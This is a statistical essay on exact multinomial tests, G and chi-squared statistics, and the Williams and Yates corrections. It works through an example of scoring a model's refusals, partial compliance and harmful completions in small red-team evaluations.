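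That argument is sound if all departures from the standard matter equally, but a red team usually cares about departures in one direction. If one of the eight refusals in (8, 0, 2) had been a case of partial compliance, the model would have behaved slightly worse, yet the exact p-value under G would rise from 0.042 to 0.31. This happens because the standard expects 1.5 cases of partial compliance, so G counts having none as a further departure, even though a red team would not object to it. At the 5% level, both G and X² reject the standard for (8, 0, 2) but not for (7, 1, 2) or (6, 2, 2).

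Refusal, partial compliance and harmful completion have a natural order of severity, which none of the three orderings uses. *Goodness-of-fit tests for discrete data* (1977), a review with an application to a scale of health impairment, recommends the discrete Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for small samples in ordered categories. This test compares running totals instead of separate counts. Under the standard, the expected totals are 8 refusals and 9.5 runs that stop short of harmful completion. The red team observed 5 and 8, so the largest gap is 3. A gap of 3 or more occurs when there are at most five refusals or at least four harmful completions, which has a probability of 0.033 under the standard. This p-value is also exact, and the test at the 5% level never passes an outcome that is worse in every respect than one it fails.

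### Weighting all categories equally

Another proposal is to drop the weights from X² and rank the outcomes by the sum of squared differences between observed and expected counts, which is the squared Euclidean distance. Perkins, Tygert and Ward (2012), in *An introduction to how χ2 and classical exact tests often wildly misreport*, argue that such tests often outperform X² and the standard exact tests by a factor of ten or more when the reference distribution is far from uniform, as a distribution of 80%, 15% and 5% is.

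The blog post *Chi square fail when many cells have small expected values* (2011) describes one of their cases, which uses genetic data from a 1992 paper by Guo and Thompson. Many of the categories have observed and expected counts at or near zero. The X² test gives a p-value of 0.693, while the unweighted test gives 0.039, which Perkins and colleagues found by simulation. Dividing by tiny expected counts amplified random noise in the rare categories, which hid a real misfit in the common ones.

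In a safety evaluation, however, the rare category matters most. For the observed (5, 3, 2), the unweighted ordering gives a p-value of 0.033, close to the others. But for (7, 0, 3) it gives 0.068, so a model with three harmful completions in ten runs would pass at the 5% level, even though a model that meets the standard would produce three or more in only 1.2% of evaluations. Ordering by probability gives (7, 0, 3) a p-value of 0.013. With three categories there is little noise to suppress, so the unweighted ordering loses sensitivity to harmful completions for little benefit.

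### The dispute over orderings

Some papers use the name "exact multinomial test" only for the version that orders outcomes by probability, and Resin describes the long argument this caused. In 1973 Tate and Hyer used that version as the benchmark for the chi-squared approximation to X². They found large errors at small expected counts, and substantial ones even at large expected counts. Radlow and Alf replied in 1975 that Tate and Hyer had compared two different tests. A test based on X² ranks outcomes by X², so its benchmark should be an exact test that ranks them the same way. With that benchmark, Radlow and Alf found smaller errors at small expected counts and negligible ones at large expected counts.

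The choice of benchmark can change which statistic looks better. Chapman compared the chi-squared p-values of X² and G with both kinds of exact p-value. G's were closer on average to those from the exact test ordered by probability, but X² usually had the smaller error when each statistic was compared with its own exact version. In the ten-run example, G's chi-squared p-value of 0.082 is 0.052 too high by the first benchmark and 0.033 too high by the second.

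Gibbons and Pratt (1975), in *P-values*, objected to ordering outcomes by probability. They showed that even with two categories, the meaning of "extreme" is uncertain when the test is two-sided. In an experiment with ten trials, a hypothesized success rate of 60% and three observed successes, the probability of three or fewer successes is 0.055. Doubling this gives a two-sided p-value of 0.110, adding the probabilities of all outcomes no more probable than the observed one gives 0.101, and including equally many values from each end of the scale gives 0.437.

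Their case against ordering by probability relies on distributions with more than one peak. They constructed one in which a value of 2 has probability 0.033 and a value of 3, nearer the centre, has probability 0.012. If the experimenter observes 3, the p-value leaves out 2, although 2 is further from the centre. This is a fair objection to a general rule, but it matters little here because multinomial probabilities have a single peak, apart from ties, and fall in every direction away from it. The p-value therefore includes all outcomes further out in the same direction as the observed counts.

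Gibbons and Pratt recommended reporting a one-directional p-value together with the direction of the departure. With three categories there is no single direction, so a report should instead name the categories with too many or too few runs. With only ten runs, the direction is unambiguous under all three orderings. Even ten refusals out of ten would not lead to rejection at the 5% level, since a model that meets the standard produces them 10.7% of the time.

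Cressie and Read wrote in their 1989 review that the test ordered by probability had caused "much confusion and contention in the literature". They agreed with Radlow and Alf that an approximation should be judged against the exact version of the same statistic. An evaluator who doesn't need an approximation still has to pick an ordering. Kotze and Gokhale defended the probability ordering in 1980, arguing that when no particular alternative is in view, it is reasonable to treat the outcomes least expected under the null hypothesis as the strongest evidence against it. The best reply is Engels's point about relative probability. In Resin's simulations, the probability ordering fell between the other two in its ability to detect most kinds of departure, and Resin suggests it as a compromise.

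The red team has to choose an ordering before seeing the counts. Otherwise, an evaluator who sees (8, 0, 2) could fail the model by ordering by G or pass it by ordering by probability, and could defend either choice from the literature. If the evaluator always reports the smallest of the three p-values, the model fails on any outcome that any of the orderings rejects, and the false-alarm rate at a nominal 5% becomes 5.9%. The increase is small in this example, but the reason for using an exact test was to keep the rate from exceeding 5%. The written standard should therefore name the ordering next to the percentages. A report that gives only "exact multinomial test, p = 0.04" omits the ordering, which the reader needs for the same reason.

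### The rejection region

Before any runs, the red team can work out the rejection region, which is the set of outcomes that will fail the model. Under probability ordering, the evaluator starts with the least probable outcome and keeps adding the next one until the total probability would exceed 5%. After (5, 3, 2) the total is 3.0%, and adding (5, 4, 1) brings it to 4.0%. The next outcome, (6, 2, 2), has a probability of 1.9% and would raise the total to 5.9%. The evaluator therefore leaves it out, and the actual size of the test is 4.0%.

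The model fails if it refuses fewer than six times or completes the harmful task more than twice. The failing outcomes are those with five or fewer refusals, along with (7, 0, 3), (6, 1, 3) and (6, 0, 4). They make up 54 of the 66 possible outcomes, but their combined probability under the standard is only 4%.

A rule this short is useful because the red team can put it in the evaluation plan and anyone can check the verdict without software. It also respects severity, unlike the regions of X² and G, and is identical to the 5% region of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. These properties happen to hold for ten runs and these percentages, so a team with a different standard should list its own region and check whether any outcome passes despite being worse than one that fails.

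Resin found that ordering outcomes by probability typically leaves the fewest in the acceptance region, the set of outcomes for which the model passes. This ordering adds the most probable outcomes first, so it needs fewer of them to reach 95% total probability. With 50 runs and a reference distribution of 10%, 70% and 20%, the region contained 108 outcomes, compared with 111 for both X² and G. In the ten-run example, all three orderings leave 12 outcomes in the region.

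### Why exact tests are conservative

Exact tests are usually conservative, meaning that their actual size is below their nominal level, because the p-value can take only as many values as there are distinct ranks among the outcomes. In the example, the closest possible values on either side of 5% are 4.0% and 5.9%, so a red team that sets a level of 5% runs the same test as one that sets 4.1% or 5.8%. The gap between nominal level and actual size depends on where the level falls among the possible values. A nominal level of 1% gives an actual size of 0.94%, while a nominal level of 10% gives only 7.8%.

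The ordering of outcomes also affects the test's actual size. At a nominal 5%, the exact tests based on X² and G have an actual size of 4.9%, because they reject (8, 0, 2) instead of the less probable (5, 4, 1). They use more of the permitted false-alarm rate, which usually helps catch bad models, although how much it helps depends on how the model is bad.

In theory, the evaluator can remove the conservatism by randomising the test. The ten-run test ordered by probability would reject (6, 2, 2) with probability 0.52, which would make its size exactly 5%. Resin randomises tests in this way to compare different orderings at equal sizes. But developers are unlikely to accept a safety verdict that depends on a random draw, and two teams with identical counts could reach opposite conclusions.

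The mid-p value is a more practical compromise. Gibbons and Pratt define it as the average of the ordinary p-value and the probability of an outcome strictly more extreme than the observed one. This counts only half the probability of the observed outcome and any others tied with it. Under probability ordering, the ordinary p-value of (5, 3, 2) is 0.0300 and the probability of a more extreme outcome is 0.0230, so the mid-p value is 0.0265. Under ordering by G, the mid-p value is 0.045.

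As Gibbons and Pratt explain, using the mid-p value is equivalent to choosing the rejection region whose size is closest to the nominal level, even if that size is above it. In the example, (6, 2, 2) has a mid-p value of 0.0497, so a mid-p test at the 5% level would also reject this outcome, and the test's actual size would be 5.9%. With X² or G, the mid-p test rejects the same outcomes as the ordinary exact test and its size stays at 4.9%, but this is not guaranteed for another standard or another number of runs.

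The choice between the ordinary p-value and the mid-p value depends on what the red team has promised. If it has told a developer that a model meeting the standard will fail the test no more than 5% of the time, it must use the ordinary p-value. If it wants a false-alarm rate near 5% and can accept one slightly above, the mid-p value gives it more power from the same small sample. The team can also calculate the actual size of either test beforehand, by adding up the probabilities of the outcomes in its rejection region, instead of relying on the test's general reputation.

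### Searching outward from the expected counts

Listing every outcome is easy for ten runs but soon becomes slow as categories are added. A hundred runs have 5,151 possible outcomes with three categories and about 4.6 million with five. Engels gives the example of 556 pea seeds from Gregor Mendel's experiments, which have about 29 million possible outcomes when sorted into four types and about 455 billion when sorted into six. Listing all 455 billion would have taken Engels's computer more than an hour.

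Resin's algorithm avoids most of this work by adding up the probabilities of the outcomes less extreme than the observed one, which lie close together around the expected counts, and subtracting the total from 1. It starts near the expected counts and moves outward one step at a time, measuring the distance between two outcomes by the number of runs that would have to change category. It stops when no outcome at the current distance is less extreme than the observed one.

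In the example the expected counts are 8, 1.5 and 0.5, so (8, 1, 1) is a suitable starting point. With outcomes ordered by probability, the search for (5, 3, 2) goes as follows:

| Distance from (8, 1, 1) | Outcomes at this distance | Less extreme than (5, 3, 2) | Their probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.113 | 0.113 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 0.570 | 0.684 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 0.248 | 0.932 |
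| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0.038 | 0.970 |
| 4 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0.970 |

The p-value is 1 − 0.970, or 0.030, as before, after a look at 26 outcomes instead of 66.

The search is exact only if there are no outcomes less extreme than the observed one beyond the distance at which it found none. Resin proved that this holds when outcomes are ordered by probability, X² or G. Under each ordering, any two outcomes below a given degree of extremeness are linked by a chain that never goes above it, where each step moves one run to a different category. A less extreme outcome further out would need such a chain back to the centre, which would have to pass through the distance at which the search found none.

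For n runs and m categories, the number of possible outcomes grows in proportion to n^(m − 1), while the number that Resin's algorithm has to search grows in proportion to n^((m − 1)/2), provided that the p-value isn't vanishingly small. With three categories, ten times as many runs mean about a hundred times as many possible outcomes but only about ten times as many to search. Both numbers still grow exponentially with the number of categories, so the method suits evaluations with a handful of categories.

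Resin timed the algorithm on randomly generated problems with 100 observations in five categories. It took an average of 0.59 milliseconds per problem, compared with 29.76 for full enumeration. Branch and bound, an earlier exact method, took 1.78 milliseconds, though it calculated only the p-value for G while the others calculated all three p-values. These differences are too small to notice when testing one model, but simulating a million evaluations to study how a test behaves would take more than eight hours with full enumeration and about ten minutes with Resin's algorithm.

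Some faster methods give up strict exactness by rounding the statistic to a grid of values. This keeps the computation manageable with many categories, but it can distort p-values of ordinary size. In one of Resin's comparisons, the exact p-value was 0.046. A grid of 1,000 values gave 0.076, while a grid of 10,000 gave the correct figure but took about 240 milliseconds. *Zero-disparity Distribution Synthesis* (Banić and Elezović, 2025) presents a faster exact method for X² that builds the distribution one category at a time, so computation grows only in proportion to the number of categories. It was developed for reference distributions that give every category the same probability, which few safety standards do.

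### Simulated p-values

When there are too many outcomes to list, the evaluator can run a Monte Carlo test, which means drawing outcomes at random from the reference distribution and counting how many are at least as extreme as the observed one. Like the full calculation, this test needs a rule for ordering outcomes by how extreme they are. Freeman's teaching poster, which presents simulation as a better approach than the chi-squared test, orders them by probability.

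The result is an estimate of the exact p-value p, and with B simulated outcomes its standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / B)

For the pea seeds in six categories, Engels drew 100,000 outcomes and obtained a p-value of 0.0150 with a standard error of 0.0004, which is precise enough for almost any purpose. When the exact p-value is close to the nominal level, a simulation with too few outcomes can put the estimate on the wrong side of it. The ten-run example has an exact p-value of 0.0488 under G. With 10,000 simulated outcomes, the standard error is 0.0022, and about 29% of such simulations would put the p-value above 0.05. With a million, the standard error falls to 0.0002 and this almost never happens.

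If none of the simulated outcomes is as extreme as the observed one, the estimated p-value is zero, although the true p-value is not. The usual remedy is to count the observed outcome as one of the simulations, which adds one to both the number of extreme outcomes and the number of simulations. With 10,000 simulations, the smallest possible p-value is then about 0.0001.

Simulation can be slower than listing every possible outcome. In Resin's timings, simulating 10,000 outcomes took 53.49 milliseconds, almost twice as long as listing all 4.6 million. For ten or twenty runs in three categories, there is no reason to simulate unless the runs are correlated and the evaluator is drawing from a Dirichlet-multinomial model.

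### Software

Three R packages run the test. EMT and XNomial both list every outcome, but XNomial uses compiled code and is much faster. It also has a separate function for simulation. By default, XNomial prints only the p-value from ordering outcomes by G, and users must request a detailed report to see the other two. Resin's *ExactMultinom* (2025) implements the outward search and calculates exact p-values for all three orderings, as well as chi-squared and simulated p-values.

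LibreTexts' handbook chapter *Exact Test of Goodness of Fit* advises switching to a chi-squared or G test at around a thousand observations. At that size, the exact calculation may be difficult for computers, and the approximate tests give almost the same answer. Few red-team evaluations have that many observations.

*ExactMultinom* stops searching once the p-value is certain to be below a threshold and then returns 0, which can mislead a user. A report should give this result as "smaller than the threshold". Resin recommends a threshold no lower than 10^−8, because rounding errors in the long sums can otherwise produce negative p-values. Reference probabilities far below 1/n, such as 0.01% with 100 runs, made early versions of the search very slow. The current version skips outcomes with implausibly many runs in the rare category, and the probability it ignores is far too small to affect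 a verdict.

### A reference probability of zero

Some developers may want a standard that gives harmful completions a probability of zero. X² and G can't be computed under that standard because both formulas would divide by zero. The exact test still works. Any result with a harmful completion has probability zero under the standard, so the p-value is 0 and the model fails, whatever happened in the other runs. If there are no harmful completions, the evaluator drops that category and tests the remaining two.

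This makes the verdict depend entirely on the label of one run. A judge that wrongly marks one harmless answer in a hundred as a harmful completion would fail a perfect model in about 10% of ten-run evaluations. Passing is also weak evidence of safety, because a model that completes the harmful task in 10% of runs has a 35% chance of passing a ten-run evaluation.

A small positive probability usually expresses the developer's intention better than zero does. If the standard allows harmful completions in 0.1% of runs, a model that just meets it will produce at least one in about 1% of ten-run evaluations. One harmful completion is then strong evidence that the model fails the standard, but not proof, and the red team has a reason to reread the transcript before announcing a failure. The expected count of harmful completions is only 0.01, which makes a chi-squared p-value hard to trust, but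 the exact test needs no minimum expected count.

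## Correcting the likelihood-ratio statistic with Williams's divisor

Williams's correction, the alternative to an exact test, divides G by a number slightly above one. In the ten-run example, this raises the p-value from 0.082 to 0.130, further from the exact p-value of 0.049 under the same ordering. This happens because the correction relies on a series that works for large expected counts but fails for an expected count of 0.5.

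### From Bartlett to Williams

The mean of a chi-squared distribution equals its degrees of freedom, which is 2 for three categories. In small samples the mean of G is usually higher. As a result, G usually rejects a true null hypothesis too often, as Hosmane (1990) describes in *Smoothing of Likelihood Ratio Statistic for Equiprobable Multinomial Goodness-of-Fit*.

M. S. Bartlett proposed a remedy in 1937 for a different likelihood-ratio test, which checks whether several groups have the same variance. Cribari-Neto and Cordeiro (1996), in *On Bartlett and Bartlett-Type Corrections*, set out the argument. Suppose that under the null hypothesis the mean of the statistic is approximately

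degrees of freedom × (1 + b/n)

where n is the sample size and b is a constant that the analyst can calculate or estimate. Dividing the statistic by 1 + b/n then brings its mean back to the degrees of freedom, apart from an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/n².

Lawley (1956) developed the general theory in *A General Method for Approximating to the Distribution of Likelihood Ratio Criteria*. Lawley found that, to a first approximation, the statistic behaves like a chi-squared variable multiplied by 1 + b/n, so dividing by that factor corrects its variance and higher moments as well as its mean. Bickel and Ghosh (1990), in *A Decomposition for the Likelihood Ratio Statistic and the Bartlett Correction*, later proved rigorously that, under regularity conditions, the remaining error is of order 1/n², so doubling a large sample would cut it to about a quarter.

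David Williams applied the method to tables of counts in 1976. Because G is an explicit function of the counts, he could calculate its mean directly instead of using Lawley's complicated general formula. Sharp (2008), in *Tests for Independence in Two-Way Contingency Tables with Small Samples*, points out that Williams did not check the resulting divisors empirically.

### Deriving the divisor

Take one category with reference probability π, observed count x and expected count e = nπ, and write u for the difference x − e. Expanding the category's term in G around the expected count gives

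2x ln(x/e) = 2u + u²/e − u³/(3e²) + u⁴/(6e³) − …

Over all categories, the 2u terms sum to zero because the observed and expected counts have the same total, and the u²/e terms sum to Pearson's X². G is therefore X² plus a series of smaller terms when the counts are close to their expected values.

The next step is to average each term over all the results that could occur under the null hypothesis. The average of u² is nπ(1 − π), so u²/e has an average of 1 − π. With k categories these averages add up to k − 1, the degrees of freedom. (The mean of X² is therefore exactly right at any sample size.) The excess in the mean of G comes from the later terms. To order 1/n, their averages are

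- −(1 − π)(1 − 2π) / (3nπ) for the cubic term
- (1 − π)² / (2nπ) for the fourth-power term

Together these come to (1/π − π)/(6n). Adding up the categories gives

mean of G ≈ (k − 1) + (Σ1/π − 1) / (6n)

where Σ1/π is the sum of the reciprocals of the reference probabilities. Dividing by k − 1 gives the Williams divisor:

q = 1 + (Σ1/π − 1) / (6n(k − 1))

The reciprocals make the rarest category count most. Under the standard of 80%, 15% and 5%, they are 1.25, 6.67 and 20, so harmful completion supplies more than two thirds of the total of 27.92. The divisor for ten runs is

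q = 1 + 26.92 / (6 × 10 × 2) = 1.224

The corrected G is 5.004/1.224, or 4.087, and its p-value is exp(−4.087/2), or 0.130.

Lawley's version multiplied the statistic by a factor instead of dividing it. Cribari-Neto and Cordeiro compare three ways of writing this kind of correction: dividing by 1 + c, multiplying by 1 − c, and multiplying by exp(−c). The three are equivalent when terms smaller than 1/n are ignored. Here c is 0.224, and they give p-values of 0.130, 0.144 and 0.135, respectively. Differences this large suggest that the ignored terms are not small.

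### Why the correction misses

Dividing the likelihood-ratio statistic by a number above one can only raise the p-value. The uncorrected p-value of 0.082 is already higher than the exact 0.049, so any such divisor would move it further from the exact value. Matching the exact value would take a divisor of about 0.83.

The Williams divisor is also too large for correcting the mean of G, which is its purpose. With ten runs, an evaluator can calculate the true mean by enumerating every possible set of category counts. The table compares the true mean with the one the expansion predicts.

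| Outcome category | Expected count | Mean predicted by the expansion | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 8 | 0.208 | 0.208 |
| Partial compliance | 1.5 | 0.959 | 1.016 |
| Harmful completion | 0.5 | 1.283 | 0.981 |
| Total | 10 | 2.449 | 2.205 |

The prediction is almost exact for refusals and slightly low for partial compliance. For harmful completions it is 0.30 too high, which accounts for the whole error in the total. Dividing G by 1.224 lowers its mean from 2.21 to 1.80, which is about as far below 2 as the original mean was above it.

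The expansion fails for harmful completions because the series converges only when the observed count is no more than twice the expected count. With an expected count of 0.5, one harmful completion is at the limit and two are beyond it. For two, the true value is 5.545, but the terms of the series are 3, 4.5, −4.5, 6.75, −12.15 and 24.3, and they keep growing in magnitude. The red team most needs the test to be accurate when an evaluation has two or more harmful completions.

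Cahusac (2025) describes the same limit in an argument against X², which keeps only the squared term of the series. The argument comes from a very short paper that Ken Williams, not the author of the divisor, also published in 1976. Ken Williams objected that the logarithmic series breaks down once the gap between observed and expected counts equals the expected count, and recommended the likelihood-ratio test instead. That advice supports using G itself, but the objection applies to the divisor too, because the divisor comes from the same series. (An empty category also has a gap equal to its expected count. This does no harm to G, since the series for x ln x still adds up to the right value there.)

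Event-rate models have a similar problem. Klingberg (2021) advises against Bartlett's adjustment for them when events are rare or the sample is small, because the series for the mean of the likelihood ratio converges too slowly.

Even if the divisor were computed from the true mean of G, it would be about 1.10 and the p-value would be 0.103, which is still further from 0.049 than the uncorrected p-value. Lawley's argument treats G as a scaled chi-squared variable, and with ten runs it isn't one. A chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom, scaled to have a mean of 2.21, would have a variance of about 4.9. The true variance of G is about 2.9, already below the unscaled chi-squared variance of 4, and dividing G by anything above one reduces it further.

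This mismatch arises because a few outcomes account for much of the probability. A model that meets the standard refuses all ten times in 10.7% of evaluations, which gives a G of 4.46. This outcome alone contributes more than a fifth of the mean of G. It also makes the exact p-value change abruptly, as the three outcomes below show.

| Outcome | G | Uncorrected p-value | Williams-corrected p-value | Exact p-value, ordered by G |
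|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0, 0) | 4.46 | 0.107 | 0.162 | 0.167 |
| (5, 4, 1) | 4.53 | 0.104 | 0.157 | 0.059 |
| (5, 3, 2) | 5.00 | 0.082 | 0.130 | 0.049 |

The correction works very well for ten refusals. For (5, 4, 1), G is only 0.07 higher, but the exact p-value is about a third as large because it no longer includes the 10.7% probability of ten refusals. The chi-squared distribution is smooth, so the chi-squared p-value barely changes between the two outcomes, whatever the divisor.

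Theorists had reason to expect this problem because, as Sharp explains, Lawley's method assumes a continuous variable, while counts are discrete. According to Sharp, Frydenberg and Jensen reported in 1989 that the method is seriously in error for one-way tables with three or four categories, though other statisticians thought this too pessimistic.

### More terms make it worse

If the trouble is that the expansion stops too early, the obvious remedy is to add the next term. P. J. Smith and colleagues did this in 1981. Sharp gives their divisor as

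q = 1 + (Σ1/π − 1) / (6n(k − 1)) + (Σ1/π² − Σ1/π) / (6n²(k − 1))

In the example, Σ1/π² is 446.0, so the new term is 418.1/1,200, or 0.348. The divisor rises from 1.224 to 1.573, the corrected G falls to 3.182, and the p-value becomes 0.204. The predicted mean of G is now 3.15, compared with a true mean of 2.21.

For a rare category with expected count e, the first correction to the mean is roughly 1/(6e) and the second roughly 1/(6e²), so the second is about 1/e times the first. The second is about a fifth of the first when e is 5, but about twice the first when e is 0.5.

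The divisor of Smith and colleagues does better in the setting they tested, where all categories have the same reference probability. If the standard gave each of the three outcomes a probability of one third, all three expected counts for ten runs would be 3.33 and the true mean of G would be 2.20. Williams's formula gives 2.13, and the extra term in the second-order formula brings the estimate closer, to 2.16.

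Before using either formula, an evaluator can compare the second-order term with the first-order term. If the second-order term is close to the first-order term or larger, the expansion is too inaccurate to rely on. Under the example's standard, the second-order term is larger for any evaluation with fewer than 16 runs. The correction is therefore least trustworthy in small evaluations, where it is also largest. With 100 runs the two divisors are 1.022 and 1.026, so it hardly matters which one the evaluator uses, or whether they correct at all.

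The expansion can fail even when the total number of runs is large. Agresti and Yang (1987) explain that the standard theory requires the expected count in every category to grow, and that its approximations can be poor in sparse tables despite a large total. Suppose a stricter standard allows 80% refusals, 19.9% partial compliance and 0.1% harmful completions, and the red team makes 100 runs. The expected count of harmful completions is 0.1, and the Williams divisor is 1.84. But the true mean of G is about 1.48, which is below the chi-squared mean of 2, so matching the means would require a divisor below one. Dividing by 1.84 instead nearly halves a statistic that is already too small on average.

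Even where the expansion is accurate, an accurate mean does not guarantee accurate p-values, because a test uses only the upper tail of the distribution. Hosmane writes that statisticians matched the mean "in the hope that" the rest of the distribution would improve. In Sharp's simulations of two-way tables, the divisor that usually matched the mean most closely did not give the most accurate rejection rates.

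### The equal-probability shortcut

Many textbooks and programs use a simpler formula:

q = 1 + (k + 1) / (6n)

When the k reference probabilities are equal, each is 1/k, so Σ1/π is k² and the factor (k² − 1)/(k − 1) in Williams's divisor simplifies to k + 1. Equal probabilities minimize Σ1/π, so using k + 1 when the probabilities are unequal makes the divisor too small.

For the ten-run example, the shortcut gives a divisor of 1 + 4/60, or 1.067, while the full formula gives 1.224. The corrected G is then 4.691 and the p-value 0.096. This is closer to the exact 0.049 than the full formula's 0.130, but only because the correction moves the p-value away from the exact value and the shortcut corrects less.

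Equal probabilities are natural in some other fields. An analyst testing whether measurements follow a given curve has to divide the scale into classes, and can choose boundaries that make every class equally likely. Hosmane notes that this choice gives the most sensitive tests, and lists several small-sample studies of G that assume it. A red team can't choose its categories this way because they have set meanings, and no sensible standard would expect as many harmful completions as refusals.

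*Small numbers in chi-square and G–tests*, in the Handbook of Biological Statistics, gives the shortcut without its condition. It uses the equivalent form 1 + (a² − 1)/(6nv), where a is the number of categories and v the degrees of freedom. It also says that readers can divide either G or the chi-squared statistic by this number. The derivation does not justify dividing X², since the mean of X² already equals its degrees of freedom.

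Some software uses the same formula. An R function by Hurd (2001), included in the package Biostrings, calculates expected counts from any reference probabilities the user supplies. If the user requests Williams's correction, however, the function computes the divisor from only the number of categories and the sample size. Comments in the code cite the third edition of Sokal and Rohlf's textbook *Biometry* for this calculation.

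Other packages have different defaults. DescTools' *G-Test for Count Data* lists Hurd as an author of its function but does not state the formula for the divisor. The function applies no correction unless the user requests one. In a teaching package, the function *g.test*, which also takes its divisor from Sokal and Rohlf, applies Williams's correction by default, so a user could report a corrected p-value without having chosen the correction. AMR's *G-test for Count Data*, from a package for data on antimicrobial resistance, offers no correction.

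An evaluator can check which formula a program uses by entering the counts 5, 3 and 2 with reference probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The full formula gives a corrected G of 4.087, and the shortcut gives 4.691. Without any correction, the result is 5.004.

The error matters less in larger samples. One example on the DescTools help page has 186 observations and reference probabilities of 40%, 20%, 20%, 19% and 1%. The full formula gives a divisor of 1.026, and the shortcut gives 1.005. The shortcut makes only about a fifth of the intended correction, but the two corrected values of G differ by 2%.

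### Yates's correction

Williams's and Yates's corrections address different problems, though programs often list them together as if they were alternatives. Williams's divisor is meant to correct the mean of G. Yates's correction accounts for using the continuous chi-squared distribution with whole-number counts. It moves each observed count half a unit towards its expected value before the analyst calculates the statistic.

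The handbook has an example with 11 people who have torn a knee ligament, 9 in the right knee and 2 in the left. If both knees were equally at risk, the expected counts would be 5.5 each. The exact p-value is 0.065, and G gives 0.028. Yates's correction changes the counts to 8.5 and 2.5, which raises the p-value under G to 0.063. Williams's correction raises it only from 0.028 to 0.032. In this case nearly all the error comes from treating whole-number counts as continuous, which Williams's divisor does not address.

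The half-unit shift works only for tests with one degree of freedom. With two categories, any surplus in one is an equal deficit in the other, so the direction of the shift is clear. With three categories, half a run could move between them in several ways. Hurd's function stops with an error if a user requests Yates's correction for a goodness-of-fit test with more than two categories. According to the AMR help page, the correction does not apply to a G-test at all, although the knee example shows that it can work well with two categories.

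A red team could merge refusal and partial compliance into one category to make the test eligible for the continuity correction, giving observed counts of 8 and 2 and expected counts of 9.5 and 0.5. The X² p-value is 0.030 without the correction and 0.147 with it, while the exact probability of two or more harmful completions is 0.086. The correction reduces each difference between observed and expected counts by half a run, which is too much when one expected count is only 0.5.

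Yates's correction also differs from adding a small constant to empty categories, a common practice that Agresti and Yang say "can cause havoc" with the distribution of X².

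## How accurate the approximate tests are at small counts

A chi-squared p-value can be wrong for one set of counts even though the test rejects at about the right rate overall. A developer who has accepted a 5% risk of a false alarm will care most about that overall rate, which is called the test's actual size. As with an exact test, the evaluator can calculate it by adding up the probabilities of the outcomes the test rejects, here those with a statistic above the chi-squared cut-off of 5.99.

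### Two complete enumerations

The table gives the tests' actual sizes for the example's standard with 10 runs and for a null hypothesis of three equally likely categories with 12 runs.

| Null hypothesis | Runs | Smallest expected count | X² | G | Williams-corrected G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 10 | 0.5 | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| Three equal categories | 12 | 4 | 7.0% | 5.4% | 5.4% |

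Under the standard, the G test's false-alarm rate is less than half its nominal significance level, and Williams's correction lowers it further. The correction changes two outcomes, (6, 1, 3) and (5, 2, 3), from fail to pass, although each contains three harmful completions and the expected number under the standard is 0.5.

With equal categories, the correction changes no decision. Dividing G by 1.056 is equivalent to raising the cut-off from 5.99 to 6.32, and no possible outcome has a G between those two values. The nearest possible values are 5.55, for eight runs in one category and two in each of the others, and 6.59, for a split of eight, three and one. If G were a chi-squared variable scaled up by 1.056, the uncorrected test would have a size of 5.9% and the correction would reduce it to 5%.

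The sizes for X² are sensitive to how the cut-off is rounded, because some outcomes barely exceed it. Under the standard, (8, 0, 2) has an X² of exactly 6.00, which is above the cut-off by only 0.01. This outcome accounts for 1.9 percentage points of the test's 4.9% size. With equal categories, the splits 8–2–2 and 6–6–0 also have an X² of exactly 6.00. If an evaluator rounded the cut-off to 6 and rejected only larger values, the size would fall from 4.9% to 3.0% under the standard and from 7.0% to 4.8% with equal categories.

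Adding or removing a single run has a similar effect. These are the sizes under the standard for 9, 10 and 11 runs:

| Runs | X² | G | Williams-corrected G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 7.9% | 1.9% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| 11 | 3.4% | 2.9% | 1.0% |

Losing one of ten transcripts would raise the false-alarm rate of a red team's X² test from 4.9% to 7.9%. The false-alarm rate of G stays below 5% throughout, but G misses more failures.

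### When G rejects too often and when too rarely

G is too strict in one of the two enumerations and too lenient in the other, and earlier simulation studies found the same pattern. *Small Sample Comparisons of Exact Levels for Chi-Square Goodness-of-fit Statistics* (Larntz, 1975), a report that led to a 1978 journal article, compared the statistics at small expected counts. It found that G rejected a true null hypothesis too often when the smallest expected counts were between 2 and 4.

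Koehler and Larntz (1978), in *An Empirical Investigation of Goodness-of-Fit Statistics for Sparse Multinomials*, extended the work to much smaller expected counts. They simulated 2,500 samples for each combination of null hypothesis, number of categories and average expected count, using nine null hypotheses, 3 to 1,000 categories, and average expected counts from 0.25 to 5. With the chi-squared cut-off, G rejected too rarely when most expected counts were below 0.5 and too often when most were between 1 and 5, with the largest excess near 2.

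The errors can be very large when there are many categories. With 1,000 equally likely categories and an expected count of 1 in each, the G-test at a nominal 5% level rejected the true null hypothesis in 98% of samples. With 100 categories, it rejected in 12.6% of samples when the expected count in each category was 5, and in only 0.24% when the expected count was 0.5.

The reason is how the two statistics treat empty and nearly empty categories. The table shows how much a category with no runs or one run adds to each statistic. The terms of G are in the adjusted form used earlier for comparison with X².

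| Expected count | Empty: X² | Empty: G | One run: X² | One run: G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

An empty category adds twice as much to G as to X². When the expected count is 2, a category is empty about 14% of the time and adds 4 to G each time, which pushes G over the cut-off too often. When the expected count is 0.1, the category is nearly always empty and adds almost nothing to either statistic. But a single run in that category adds 8.1 to X², which is enough to reject by itself when there are three categories, and only 2.8 to G.

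The stricter standard from the previous section is 80% refusals, 19.9% partial compliance and 0.1% harmful completions, so the expected count of harmful completions in 100 runs is 0.1. One harmful completion is enough to fail a model under the X² test, and a model that meets the standard produces at least one in 9.5% of evaluations. The actual size of the X² test is about 11%. The size of the G test is about 2%, which Williams's correction reduces to about 0.2%.

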